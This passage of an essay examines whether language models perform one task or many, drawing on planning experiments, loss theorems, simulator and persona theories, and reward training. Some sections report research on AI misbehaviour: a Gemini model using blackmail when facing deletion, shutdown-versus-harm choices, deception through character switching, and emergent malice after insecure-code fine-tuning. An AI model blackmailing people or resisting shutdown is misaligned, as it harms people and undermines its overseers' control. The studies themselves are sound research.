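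The arguments for the many-task view fall at different points on this spectrum. The weighted-sum argument is near the task-based end. If the training text contains arithmetic, the loss trains the network on arithmetic, and the only novelty is that one procedure trains it on every task at once. GPT-2's translations are somewhere in the middle, since it had seen a little French and a few translated phrases but wasn't trained specifically to translate. Success on a kind of problem that the training text doesn't contain would be at the far end. So the range of tasks included in prediction is a good reason to expect a model to be competent at common ones, but a much weaker reason to expect it to handle unfamiliar ones.

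### A planning task that training misses

The arguments so far concern what a very good predictor could do. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed that ordinary training can fail to produce such a predictor, even for an easy problem.

Bachmann and Nagarajan first set aside a more familiar complaint, that errors accumulate while a model generates text. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has a chance of $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, of containing at least one error. But this calculation assumes that the model is right 99% of the time at each step, so it has already learned to predict very well. Software that checked the output and went back after a mistake might then correct the answer. They were worried about an earlier failure, during training, that no such software could repair.

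In training, a network always receives the correct preceding tokens, even where it would have produced different ones, which is called *teacher forcing*. To test its effects, Bachmann and Nagarajan used star-shaped graphs, in which several arms, each a chain of numbered nodes, run outwards from a central node. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then names the central node and the node at the end of one arm. The correct answer is the path between them.

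Suppose one arm runs from 5 to 12, 31 and 8, and the other from 5 to 40, 7 and 22. If the goal is 22, the answer is 5, 40, 7, 22. Only the first step requires a decision, and a person could make it by starting at 22 and following the links backwards. But when the network is trained to predict 7, its input already includes 40, so it only needs to look up the link that starts at 40. It can predict every later node the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer.

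Once the network has learned this trick, it learns nothing further from predicting the later nodes, and it has to learn the backward search from the first step alone. That is hard because a search that goes wrong anywhere usually ends in the wrong arm. A network that gets half the procedure right therefore does no better than one that gets none of it right, so training has no gradual improvement to build on.

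Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 graphs of one shape until the networks got every training example right, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Accuracy on graphs with $d$ arms was about $1/d$ (50% for two arms, 20% for five), the same as picking an arm at random. This happened with small transformers, a pre-trained GPT-2 and Mamba, a network of a different design. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level results on star graphs of various sizes.

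The networks were capable of solving the problem. When Bachmann and Nagarajan asked for the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, even networks trained from scratch learned it, because every step was then a simple lookup. They also hid the correct earlier nodes during training. Most networks then couldn't fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs, networks learned to solve new examples.

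Other researchers have since fixed the failure by changing the training objective. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports success with networks that predict several future tokens at once. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), such networks failed on a graph with five arms of length five, while one that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it perfectly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a network that learned to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token solved close to 100% of the graphs in every layout.

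These experiments undermine any argument that a trained predictor must have an ability because the best possible predictor would need it. They do not show that next-token predictors can't plan. The networks trained on only one kind of puzzle and had to answer without writing down any working, and Bachmann and Nagarajan expect that training on examples with written-out steps would avoid the difficulty. They conjecture that stories pose the same problem, because an author often has to settle a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) accepts their result but also cites evidence from the internal workings of language models that some of them plan ahead.

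### What minimising the loss would guarantee

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, asked what a model must be able to do if training does succeed in minimising the loss. Their answer is a theorem about *distinguishers*, which are programs that read the beginning of a real document and the next $k$ tokens, and output 0 or 1. For example, a distinguisher might output 1 when a sentence is ungrammatical or a sum is wrong. Its *advantage* is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for the real ones, averaged over documents and positions.

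The theorem shows that minimising loss leaves such programs with almost no advantage. Suppose we pick a network size at random from a suitable range, then find the network with the lowest loss at that size and at a slightly larger one. If the larger network is hardly better, we keep the smaller. With a probability of at least 90%, no distinguisher up to a chosen size then has an advantage greater than a chosen number $\varepsilon$. The network has to be bigger for longer windows, larger distinguishers and smaller values of $\varepsilon$, but its size doesn't depend on document length.

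The proof uses a distinguisher to improve the model. Suppose a program flags wrong sums with an advantage of $\alpha$, looking at a window of $k$ tokens. Multiplying the probability of every flagged continuation by $e^{-\alpha}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, lowers the loss per token by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. Cao and Vempala show that a slightly larger network can make this correction internally. So if no slightly larger network lowers the loss per token by $\varepsilon^2/4k$ or more, no such program can have an advantage of $\varepsilon$ or more. For a window of ten tokens and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, this threshold is 0.00025. Minimising the loss therefore rules out all such programs without anyone having to identify them.

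Suppose a small program can check, from a short stretch of text, whether a task was done correctly. If the task is done correctly in the training text, a model with the lowest possible loss must nearly always do it correctly too. Cao and Vempala give the example of multi-step arithmetic. This result is the best theoretical support for the many-task view.

The theorem makes demanding assumptions, though. It covers recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss a network of the given size can have, measured over the whole distribution of text rather than a sample. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks fitted their 200,000 training graphs perfectly and still guessed on new ones. A small program can check whether a path reaches its goal, so a large enough network that met Cao and Vempala's assumption would have solved the task. The two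 results are therefore compatible. Only experiments can settle how close real training comes to the ideal, and Cao and Vempala do not analyse how much text training would need to reach it.

Their ideal network may also be too slow to use, because its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the window. Yudkowsky's example shows why this may be unavoidable. A short program can check the prime factors of 49,990,139,543 by multiplying them, but factoring a much larger number could take an impractical amount of computation.

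The guarantee also averages over all text, so it can miss failures on rare tasks as easily as the total loss can. If arithmetic is 1% of the text, a model that gets every sum wrong gives a distinguisher an advantage of at most 0.01, which the guarantee for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would allow. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 would rule this out, but the theorem's bound on the size of the network grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$, so the bound would be 100 million times as large.

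In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a less demanding kind of success, in which someone draws $N$ answers from a model and keeps the best. This only requires the model to give good answers enough probability. They say a model has good *coverage* if it rarely gives a response from the data $1/N$ or less of its true probability. In their experiments with a graph problem, coverage sometimes got worse while the loss kept improving, and for large $N$ coverage predicted success better than the loss did. They also proved that next-token training tends to produce good coverage, provided that the training text contains good answers reasonably often. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will usually fail on a single try, but post-training can reinforce the correct answers it does produce.

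## Views that separate the predictor from its characters or its later training

Some writers reject the assumption, made in the arguments so far, that a language model is one thing with a fixed nature whose tasks can be counted. Defenders of the simulator view distinguish the network from the characters whose words it produces, and ask about the aims of each. Others distinguish the stages of training. They hold that "next-token predictor" accurately describes a model only until its developers begin to reward it for something other than prediction.

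### One rule and many characters

*Simulators*, an essay published in 2022 under the name janus, proposes calling a model such as GPT-3 a *simulator* and the characters it produces *simulacra*, and looking for agency only in the simulacra. If the prompt describes a desperate smuggler, the model writes out plans to bribe border guards. With a different prompt, the same network produces someone with opposite aims, or a list of dates with no aims at all. This makes it hard to say what the network wants if we treat it as an agent.

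The analogy is to physics. The same physical laws govern people, who have aims, and rocks, which have none, and nobody infers that the laws themselves have aims. When a student fails an exam, we judge the student and not the laws of physics, which also produced the student who passed. Likewise, a wrong answer from GPT-3 shows how one character did with one prompt, and a different prompt may produce a character who does better. The analogy is imperfect, as the essay acknowledges. Because a network has learned only a limited amount, no prompt can produce a character who knows things that the network cannot work out.

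On this view, the network follows one rule and its characters have many aims, so the answer to "one task or many?" depends on whether the question is about the network or its characters. *Simulators* adds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill up to the limit of its own ability.

The simulator view makes different predictions from the view that the model is an agent that loves predicting text. Such an agent would have reasons to make its text easier to predict, to improve itself and to avoid being switched off. *Simulators* predicts none of this in a pre-trained model, because pre-training never scores text that the model generated itself. It also predicts that the network will write a character's death as readily as the character's success. The essay states that these predictions hold only if the trained network really does what its objective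 rewards. As with Drexler's argument about preferences, the objective alone does not establish that this condition is met.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". In a behavioural sense, a system has a goal if its behaviour reliably produces some result. In a stricter, mechanistic sense, it must represent the result internally, compare that representation with what it perceives, and use the comparison to decide what to do. A whole pre-trained model has the behavioural goal of predicting the next token, but this is too general to answer most questions people care about, such as whether the model is safe. Its characters have more specific behavioural goals, which might be to help a user or to make as many paperclips as possible. Showing that the model or a character has a goal in the mechanistic sense takes evidence about what happens inside the network.

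### Borrowed intelligence and self-prediction

The computer scientist Boaz Barak drew a more practical conclusion from the same separation in his 2023 post *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*. A forklift lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift itself has no plans for the load. Barak suggests that GPT models similarly supply intelligence to whichever agent uses them, whether a person or an AI system made from GPT by further training or a suitable prompt. His argument rests on the fact that developers used nearly all their computing power to train the models to predict continuations.

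Barak uses the comparison to predict something about society, whereas *Simulators* makes predictions about text. If agents get most of their intelligence from a model that other agents can also use, a future with many competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominant agent. Barak doesn't claim that a future with many agents would be safer. The prediction requires that rivals can use equally good models, which doesn't follow from how developers trained the models.

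*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) treats prediction as the model's basic activity but finds agency in it. A simulator, as usually described, has no effect on the world it simulates and no stable character of its own. Current models increasingly have both, because software carries out their outputs and training has given them lasting dispositions, such as a reluctance to explain how to build lethal weapons. When such a model predicts what it will do next, the prediction can cause the action.

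The post uses this loop to define actions and goals as kinds of belief. An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the system holds it. Someone who believes "I grab that glass of water" will normally grab it. A goal is a belief that the system thinks probable and that depends on its own actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal, but "The sun will rise" is not, because it doesn't depend on the person's actions. "I will freeze" is not a goal either, because the person thinks it unlikely. The definition needs no reward or utility function. The post leaves open how to extend it to long-term goals, since young athletes can aim for an Olympic medal while thinking that they probably won't win one.

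Its main example comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, who found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a test as artificial and sometimes behaved unethically anyway. In one test, the model noticed that it was playing an AI that was about to be deleted and had blackmail material, and remarked that this "perfectly fits the scenario". A model that simply wanted to impress its testers should have behaved well. According to the self-prediction account, the model continues with whatever makes its situation most coherent, which in a crude test can be misbehaviour. The simulator view also predicts this, so the example doesn't support one view over the other.

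The self-prediction account and *Simulators* differ over how stable a model will be. Under the self-prediction account, a model should keep a picture of itself from one prompt to the next and behave differently if that picture changes. In an experiment that the post cites, an AI assistant had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the description of the assistant's identity affected its choices about as much as changing the goal it was given. This is better evidence for the account than the Gemini example, but the identity description is itself part of a prompt, and *Simulators* also predicts that prompts matter a great deal.

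### One character chosen from many

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, argue that pre-training teaches a network to produce many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant, which is the only one most people meet. If they are right, training a model on a response will make it more like the kind of person who would give that response.

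This explains why models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. The same code did not have this effect when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. Someone who secretly plants a security flaw is probably malicious, but someone who writes one on request may just be following instructions.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the assistant is the only source of agency in such a system. At one extreme, only the characters have aims and the network has none. At the other, the network has aims of its own and plays the assistant to further them. In between, a simple mechanism might choose between characters. Suppose a network can produce Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024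 Olympics. The network could learn to produce Alice normally and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then deceive its users although neither character lied. A system can therefore have a behavioural goal that none of its characters has, and dividing it into an aimless network and purposeful characters misses this possibility.

### When rewards replace the text

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), a column in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper objects to calling chatbots next-token predictors at all. To show how a real next-token predictor behaves, Piper installed the purely pre-trained version of GPT-2 on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire, whereas post-trained models such as Claude and ChatGPT would answer the question.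 Piper concludes that these systems can do prediction, but that it doesn't define what they are.

GPT-2 makes the contrast look larger than it is, because it is a small, early model and nothing in the prompt indicated that an answer should come next. Marks and colleagues point out that a larger pre-trained model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant if its prompt looks like a dialogue. One research group did this by putting fourteen sample conversations in the prompt. Piper also notes that chatbots can write deliberately improbable text on request. A pure predictor could do that too, because strange words are the likely continuation after a request for them and a promise to supply them.

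The better argument is about the training objective. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the only task of early models such as GPT-2 was to match their training text. It adds that once rewards shape a model's outputs, those outputs also involve "steering". ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends with a swear word, but it will often give the joke a different punchline because its developers trained it not to swear. Hofweber and colleagues make an exception for post-trained models for a similar reason.

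The supplement also claims that pure prediction would eventually lead to steering anyway, because a good predictor has to direct its own attention and because steering the world can make it easier to predict. The first reason seems plausible, but that steering happens inside the network. The second doesn't apply to pre-training, where the text is fixed.

A reader commenting on Piper's column replied that models are next-token predictors at every stage. The reader argued that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions and that almost all the information is in the pre-trained model. They disagree partly about whether the term "next-token predictor" should depend only on the form of a model's output or also on what training selected that output for.

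### Reward with a penalty for change

The usual objective for training on human preferences makes this question precise. Developers want high rewards, but they also want the model to keep what it learned from text. Let $p_0$ be the pre-trained model's distribution over responses, $p$ the distribution after further training, and $r(x)$ the reward for a response $x$. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

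The first term is the average reward. The second contains the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the pre-trained model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible distribution is

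$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for $r(x)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

Training cannot change the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum.

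Suppose a pre-trained model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. The rewards are 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is then 1 for the first answer and $e^2$, about 7.39, for the second. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives 0.8 and about 1.478. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. The table compares this optimum with leaving the model unchanged and with always giving the rewarded answer.

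| Probability of the second answer | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. With $\beta=5$ the second answer's probability rises only to 0.23, and with $\beta=0.1$ it rises above 0.999. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They cite work on translation, summarisation and story-writing in which models trained only for reward wrote less fluent and less varied text.

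### Whether the result is still prediction

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pre-trained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the example, the prior odds are 4 to 1 against the second answer, and the reward favours it by 7.39 to 1. The resulting odds are 7.39 to 4 in its favour, which again gives 65%. On this reading, post-training gives a predictor new evidence about which text it is predicting.

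This reading is sometimes literally correct. If a reward only rules out swear words, the best distribution is the original one restricted to texts without them. Sampling from the pre-trained model and throwing away every text that contains a swear word would give the same result. Korbak and colleagues even doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They point out that maximising reward without the penalty damages models, while some methods that aim at a target distribution without maximising reward work about as well as the usual objective.

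The reply is that the new probabilities no longer estimate how any existing text continues. We can check the original 0.2 by collecting texts that begin in the same way and counting how often the second answer follows. There are no such texts for the 0.65, which would have been 0.23 or 0.999 if the developers had chosen a different $\beta$. A defender could say that the model now predicts what an ideal assistant would write, but this claim is very hard to refute, because the formula alone would let us describe almost any trained model as an updated predictor. Any new distribution $p$ that gives some probability to the same responses as $p_0$ is exactly the optimum for the reward $r(x)=\beta\log(p(x)/p_0(x))$.

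On a more substantial version, a pre-trained network implicitly considers many hypotheses about where a text came from, and fine-tuning strengthens those that predicted the responses used in training. Marks and colleagues report evidence that this is somewhat too strong. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decided between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, with the meanings of heads and tails also swapped, it strongly favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. The pre-trained model it was fine-tuned from chose that result close to 50% of the time.

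Odds of 88 to 1 are a poor prediction of what a user will report about a fair coin, and post-training made the prediction worse. The assistant's preferences may have leaked into the other characters that the network produces, which would explain this without a hidden agent in the network. There is also evidence that much of the original predictor survives. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, it treated them as part of a programmer's notebook file and completed the file.

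Real training also only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. The worked example shows what scores best under the objective, and a model halfway through training may still be far from that.

### What reward training adds

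Piper attributes almost all the intelligent behaviour of chatbots to the training that follows pre-training, while the reader who objected attributes almost all their information to pre-training. The formula can't settle this, because it only reweights responses that the pre-trained model might already give, and a language model gives some probability to every possible text. If a response starts with a probability of one in a million and its reward is 20 times $\beta$, with no reward for anything else, its probability at the optimum is 99.8%. It would be an exaggeration to call that "drawing out an existing ability". Researchers therefore limit the number of attempts and compare the problems that each model solves at least once.

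By this measure, early results favoured the pre-trained models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that pre-trained models could already produce the reasoning seen in their reward-trained versions. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank as reward training went on. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems a small model got right only after reward training. Before that training, the model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each. Much longer training seemed to improve its reasoning modestly.

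In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled what the models knew beforehand. They used puzzles in disguised arithmetic, some easier to solve forwards from the start and others backwards from the result. They taught one group of models to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to do either at random. They then rewarded all of them for correct answers to longer puzzles. The forward models levelled off at about 60% correct and the backward models at about 50%. The models taught both methods learned which to use for which puzzle and got at least 95% right. No model invented a method it hadn't been taught.

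Reward training has difficulty producing anything new. A common procedure compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by showing models a few teacher-written solutions to problems at or just beyond their limits before continuing with rewards. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The models got the new methods from text they were given to imitate, so rewards account for only part of the gain.

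Reward training can also teach a model to combine abilities it already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used invented biographies to test whether models could combine facts stored in their weights with facts in the prompt. Models trained directly on worked examples got 90% right on familiar material and 18% on new material. Reward training produced a more general skill, but only in models that had already mastered using each kind of fact separately. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that models can complete new chains of reasoning when they get better at the individual steps. A ten-step chain succeeds about once in a thousand attempts if each step succeeds half the time, but in about 35% of attempts if each step succeeds 90% of the time. This is a new ability if one counts solved problems, or an old ability made reliable if one counts steps.

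In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave tool-using models 100 questions that needed two searches, where the second search depended on the result of the first. The reward-trained model solved five questions that the original had missed in 64 attempts, and missed one that the original had solved. Chance may explain much of this difference. On mathematics problems without tools, which weren't part of the training, each model solved three problems that the other missed. Also, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time.

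Most of these experiments used fairly small models, with at most eight billion weights. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would make models less like their pre-trained versions. They also report that developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and that the assistant character did not become a noticeably worse guide to how models behave.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how pre-training and reward training contribute to the same answer. On 120 competition mathematics problems, a pre-trained model got 10.0% right on a single attempt, and the same model after reward training got 19.3%. They then let the pre-trained model write the solutions, but replaced its token with the reward-trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised the score from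 10.0% to 18.4%. Just making the pre-trained model begin with "Alright", as the reward-trained model always did, raised the score from 10.0% to 13.2%. Making the pre-trained model favour its own most probable solutions brought no consistent gain, so reward training had done more than strengthen the model's existing preferences.

In these experiments, the pre-trained model could already write about 96% of a good solution, but without the other 4% it usually got the problem wrong. So the reader's claim about where the information is stored and Piper's claim about where the useful behaviour comes from can both be largely true of the same system. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained model alone. Zhang and colleagues connect this to the greater variety of the pre-trained model's solutions, some of which reward training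 had made too rare to find.

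## How to count tasks

The arguments so far have relied, often implicitly, on four criteria for when two pieces of work count as the same task: the training objective, the format of the input and output, the standard of success, and the mechanism inside the network.

### Four counts of the same work

Suppose one model receives three prompts: a request to translate "The cat is sleeping" into French, a request for the sum of 36 and 59, and the opening of a story about a lighthouse keeper. The model writes "Le chat dort", "95" and another paragraph of the story.

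Counting by training objective gives one task for a model that has only been pre-trained, since the same loss shaped all of its weights. Post-training adds objectives, but the count still doesn't depend on how many things people ask for. This criterion also ties the count to the model's history. An identical network that arose by chance would give the same three answers, but by this count it would be doing no task, because it had no training objective.

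If we count tasks by format, the number depends on how finely we divide the formats. Text in and text out is a single format. If we separate languages and digits, there are three: English to French, digits to digits, and English to English. Writing the sum as "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" then creates a fourth task, although most people would call it the same problem. There is some reason to count it separately, because models can do much worse on sums written in words. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 pre-trained models the same additions and subtractions in digits and in words. The median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian, so a test in digits alone is weak evidence of whether a model can add in Italian.

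Counting by standard of success gives three tasks. The French has to be faithful to the English, the sum has to be right, and the story has to hold a reader's interest. These standards come from the people who use the model. A researcher testing how well the model predicts the story's published continuation would apply a different standard, which a dull paragraph might meet.

Counting tasks by mechanism requires looking inside the network. It might use one procedure for all three prompts, three separate procedures, or procedures that share some parts.

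| Criterion | Count for the three prompts | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | One, for a pre-trained model | Adding rewards in post-training |
| Format | One or three | Dividing formats more or less finely |
| Standard of success | Three | Wanting something else from the answers |
| Mechanism | Unknown from the outputs alone | Comparing larger or smaller parts of the network |

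Defenders of the single-task view mostly count tasks by objective, and their opponents mostly count them by standard of success, so both can be right about the same model. They disagree about the model only if they also claim that their criterion is the better guide to what the model does.

### Reproduction, prediction and sums

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander tests the count by objective on people. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, and the genome builds a brain that learns from experience. According to *predictive coding*, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections to predict better. Alexander suggests that a child learns addition partly because adding is the only way to predict correctly what the teacher will say after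 "three plus three is". He admits that this is an oversimplification.

An adult adding up a column of figures is not trying to reproduce or to predict a sensation. By the objective criterion, someone who keeps accounts, plays the violin and raises children does one task, or two if we count both evolution and sense prediction. That count doesn't show what the person can do. Alexander thinks that people who call a model "just" a next-token predictor make the same mistake of confusing the process that shaped a system with the computation it carries out.

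Alexander also gives an example in which a model really is predicting a token. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents quantities such as the current line's character count as positions on curves that wind through six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves. Even here, describing the process only as next-token prediction leaves out the counting and comparing.

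The AI researcher Quintin Pope described a weakness in the comparison with evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which argues against forecasts of a sudden jump in AI abilities. Evolution affects brains only indirectly, by slightly changing the balance of genes once a generation. Each brain itself makes over a billion adjustments, if we assume two per second for 20 years, and what it has learned is lost at death unless culture passes it on. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains language models, repeatedly and directly adjusts the weights that compute the answers. A defender of the single-task view can therefore say that human thought strays far from reproduction for a reason that doesn't apply to a language model, whose training controls much more closely what it learns.

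This reply works well against the comparison with reproduction but less well against the comparison with the senses, because a brain that learns from its prediction errors also adjusts the connections it computes with. Alexander acknowledges that predicting sensory input is the true counterpart of next-token prediction, and that evolution corresponds to the companies that design the models. Pope also thinks that learning within a lifetime is a more informative comparison for AI training than evolution is. But the comparison with the senses depends on how much of human learning predictive coding explains, and people also learn from rewards.

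Even if the loss controlled the network very closely, the network would still do more than one task. A part of the network that adds numbers is still doing addition, even if it exists only because adding improves predictions. The difference between evolution and gradient descent therefore matters more to whether a network could have aims of its own than to how many tasks it does.

### Tasks invented at will

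If we don't count tasks by objective, we risk the opposite mistake of finding that every system does countless tasks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses the word "task" for any subset of the inputs that a language model could receive. This definition is convenient for experiments, which usually look at a model's behaviour on chosen inputs, but it would be useless for measuring versatility. For example, a pocket calculator that can only add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 accepts 10,000 pairs. Each subset of those pairs would count as a task, so the calculator would do $2^{10{,}000}$ tasks, a number with 3,011 digits.

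Requiring each task to have a standard of success doesn't settle how to count tasks. "Add two numbers when the first is prime" has a clear standard, but there is no good reason to separate it from ordinary addition. We might instead separate two tasks when a system can succeed at one without succeeding at the other. By that test, adding primes and adding other numbers are one task for a calculator, while adding in digits and adding in Italian words are two tasks for most of the models that de Varda and colleagues tested. The same problems can therefore be one task for one system and several for another.

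### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

Blake Richards, a neuroscience and AI researcher at McGill University and Mila, has used the set of all possible tasks to argue against general intelligence. *Response to Blake Richards*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes the argument from a podcast interview. Richards starts from the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which implies that no learning method can outperform all others on every task. A method must therefore be good at some things and bad at others, or mediocre at everything. Richards concludes that no system can be good at everything.

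The theorem comes down to counting. Suppose a system has to learn a rule that gives one of $k$ outputs for each of $n$ inputs, and it has seen the correct outputs for $m$ of them. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that $k^{n-m}$ rules fit what it has seen. For any new input, each possible output is correct under exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of those rules. Whatever the system predicts, its average accuracy over all the rules is therefore

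$$\frac{k^{n-m-1}}{k^{n-m}}=\frac{1}{k},$$

which is the same as guessing at random.

In their example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the system has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations, and only one in 19 of them turns 0 into 0, as most people would expect. One of the others takes $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ and keeps the remainder after division by 19, which turns 0 into 9.

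This average gives every rule the same weight, and almost none of the rules has any pattern. A rule with yes-or-no outputs can be written as a string of ones and zeros. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) uses a standard bound, which says that at most one string in 512 can be produced by a program at least ten digits shorter than the string. The paper argues that the problems people care about are very different, because they share a lot of structure, and that neural networks tend to favour solutions with that kind of structure.

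Richards acknowledges most of this, saying that all possible tasks include "some really bizarre stuff" and that there is no proof about the tasks we might want a system to do. Richards still suspects that no single system will predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) takes the argument further. It argues that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each, and that people are also specialists who don't notice their blind spots. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had already called general intelligence a mistaken idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence,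 though Hassabis accepted that the theorem limits any finite system, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. The paper answers that people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible functions. That is true, but nearly all the others have no pattern, and it seems odd to call someone a specialist for failing to learn them.

Byrnes's reply to Richards is more useful for counting tasks. Byrnes grants that folding proteins and directing traffic have almost nothing in common, but argues that *building a system* for one has quite a lot in common with *building a system* for the other. Both require someone to work out what kind of system would solve the problem and then build it. Byrnes imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann the relevant scientific literature, a cluster of computers and 30 years for each of Richards's problems. It wouldn't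 be outlandish to expect him to solve several of them. Byrnes uses "general" to mean "not specific" rather than "universal".

This answers the claim that a general system would need a separate skill for every job. But Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem's counting also applies to learning how to learn. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, solving a hundred of them gives no information about the next. Byrnes's shared ability to work out how to solve problems is therefore possible only because real problems resemble one another in ways that can be learned from experience. That seems a safe assumption about the jobs people want done, but it is still an assumption about the world. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more general point that any claim about general learning presupposes a chosen range of tasks.

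Goldfeder and colleagues would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks, which puts them closer to Byrnes than their paper's title suggests. Richards's four jobs count as four tasks if we ask whether a system can already do them, but may count as one if we ask whether it can work out how to do them. However, Byrnes was describing future systems, and a thought experiment about von Neumann is not evidence that an existing language model has a shared ability to work out how to do different jobs.

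### Looking for tasks inside the network

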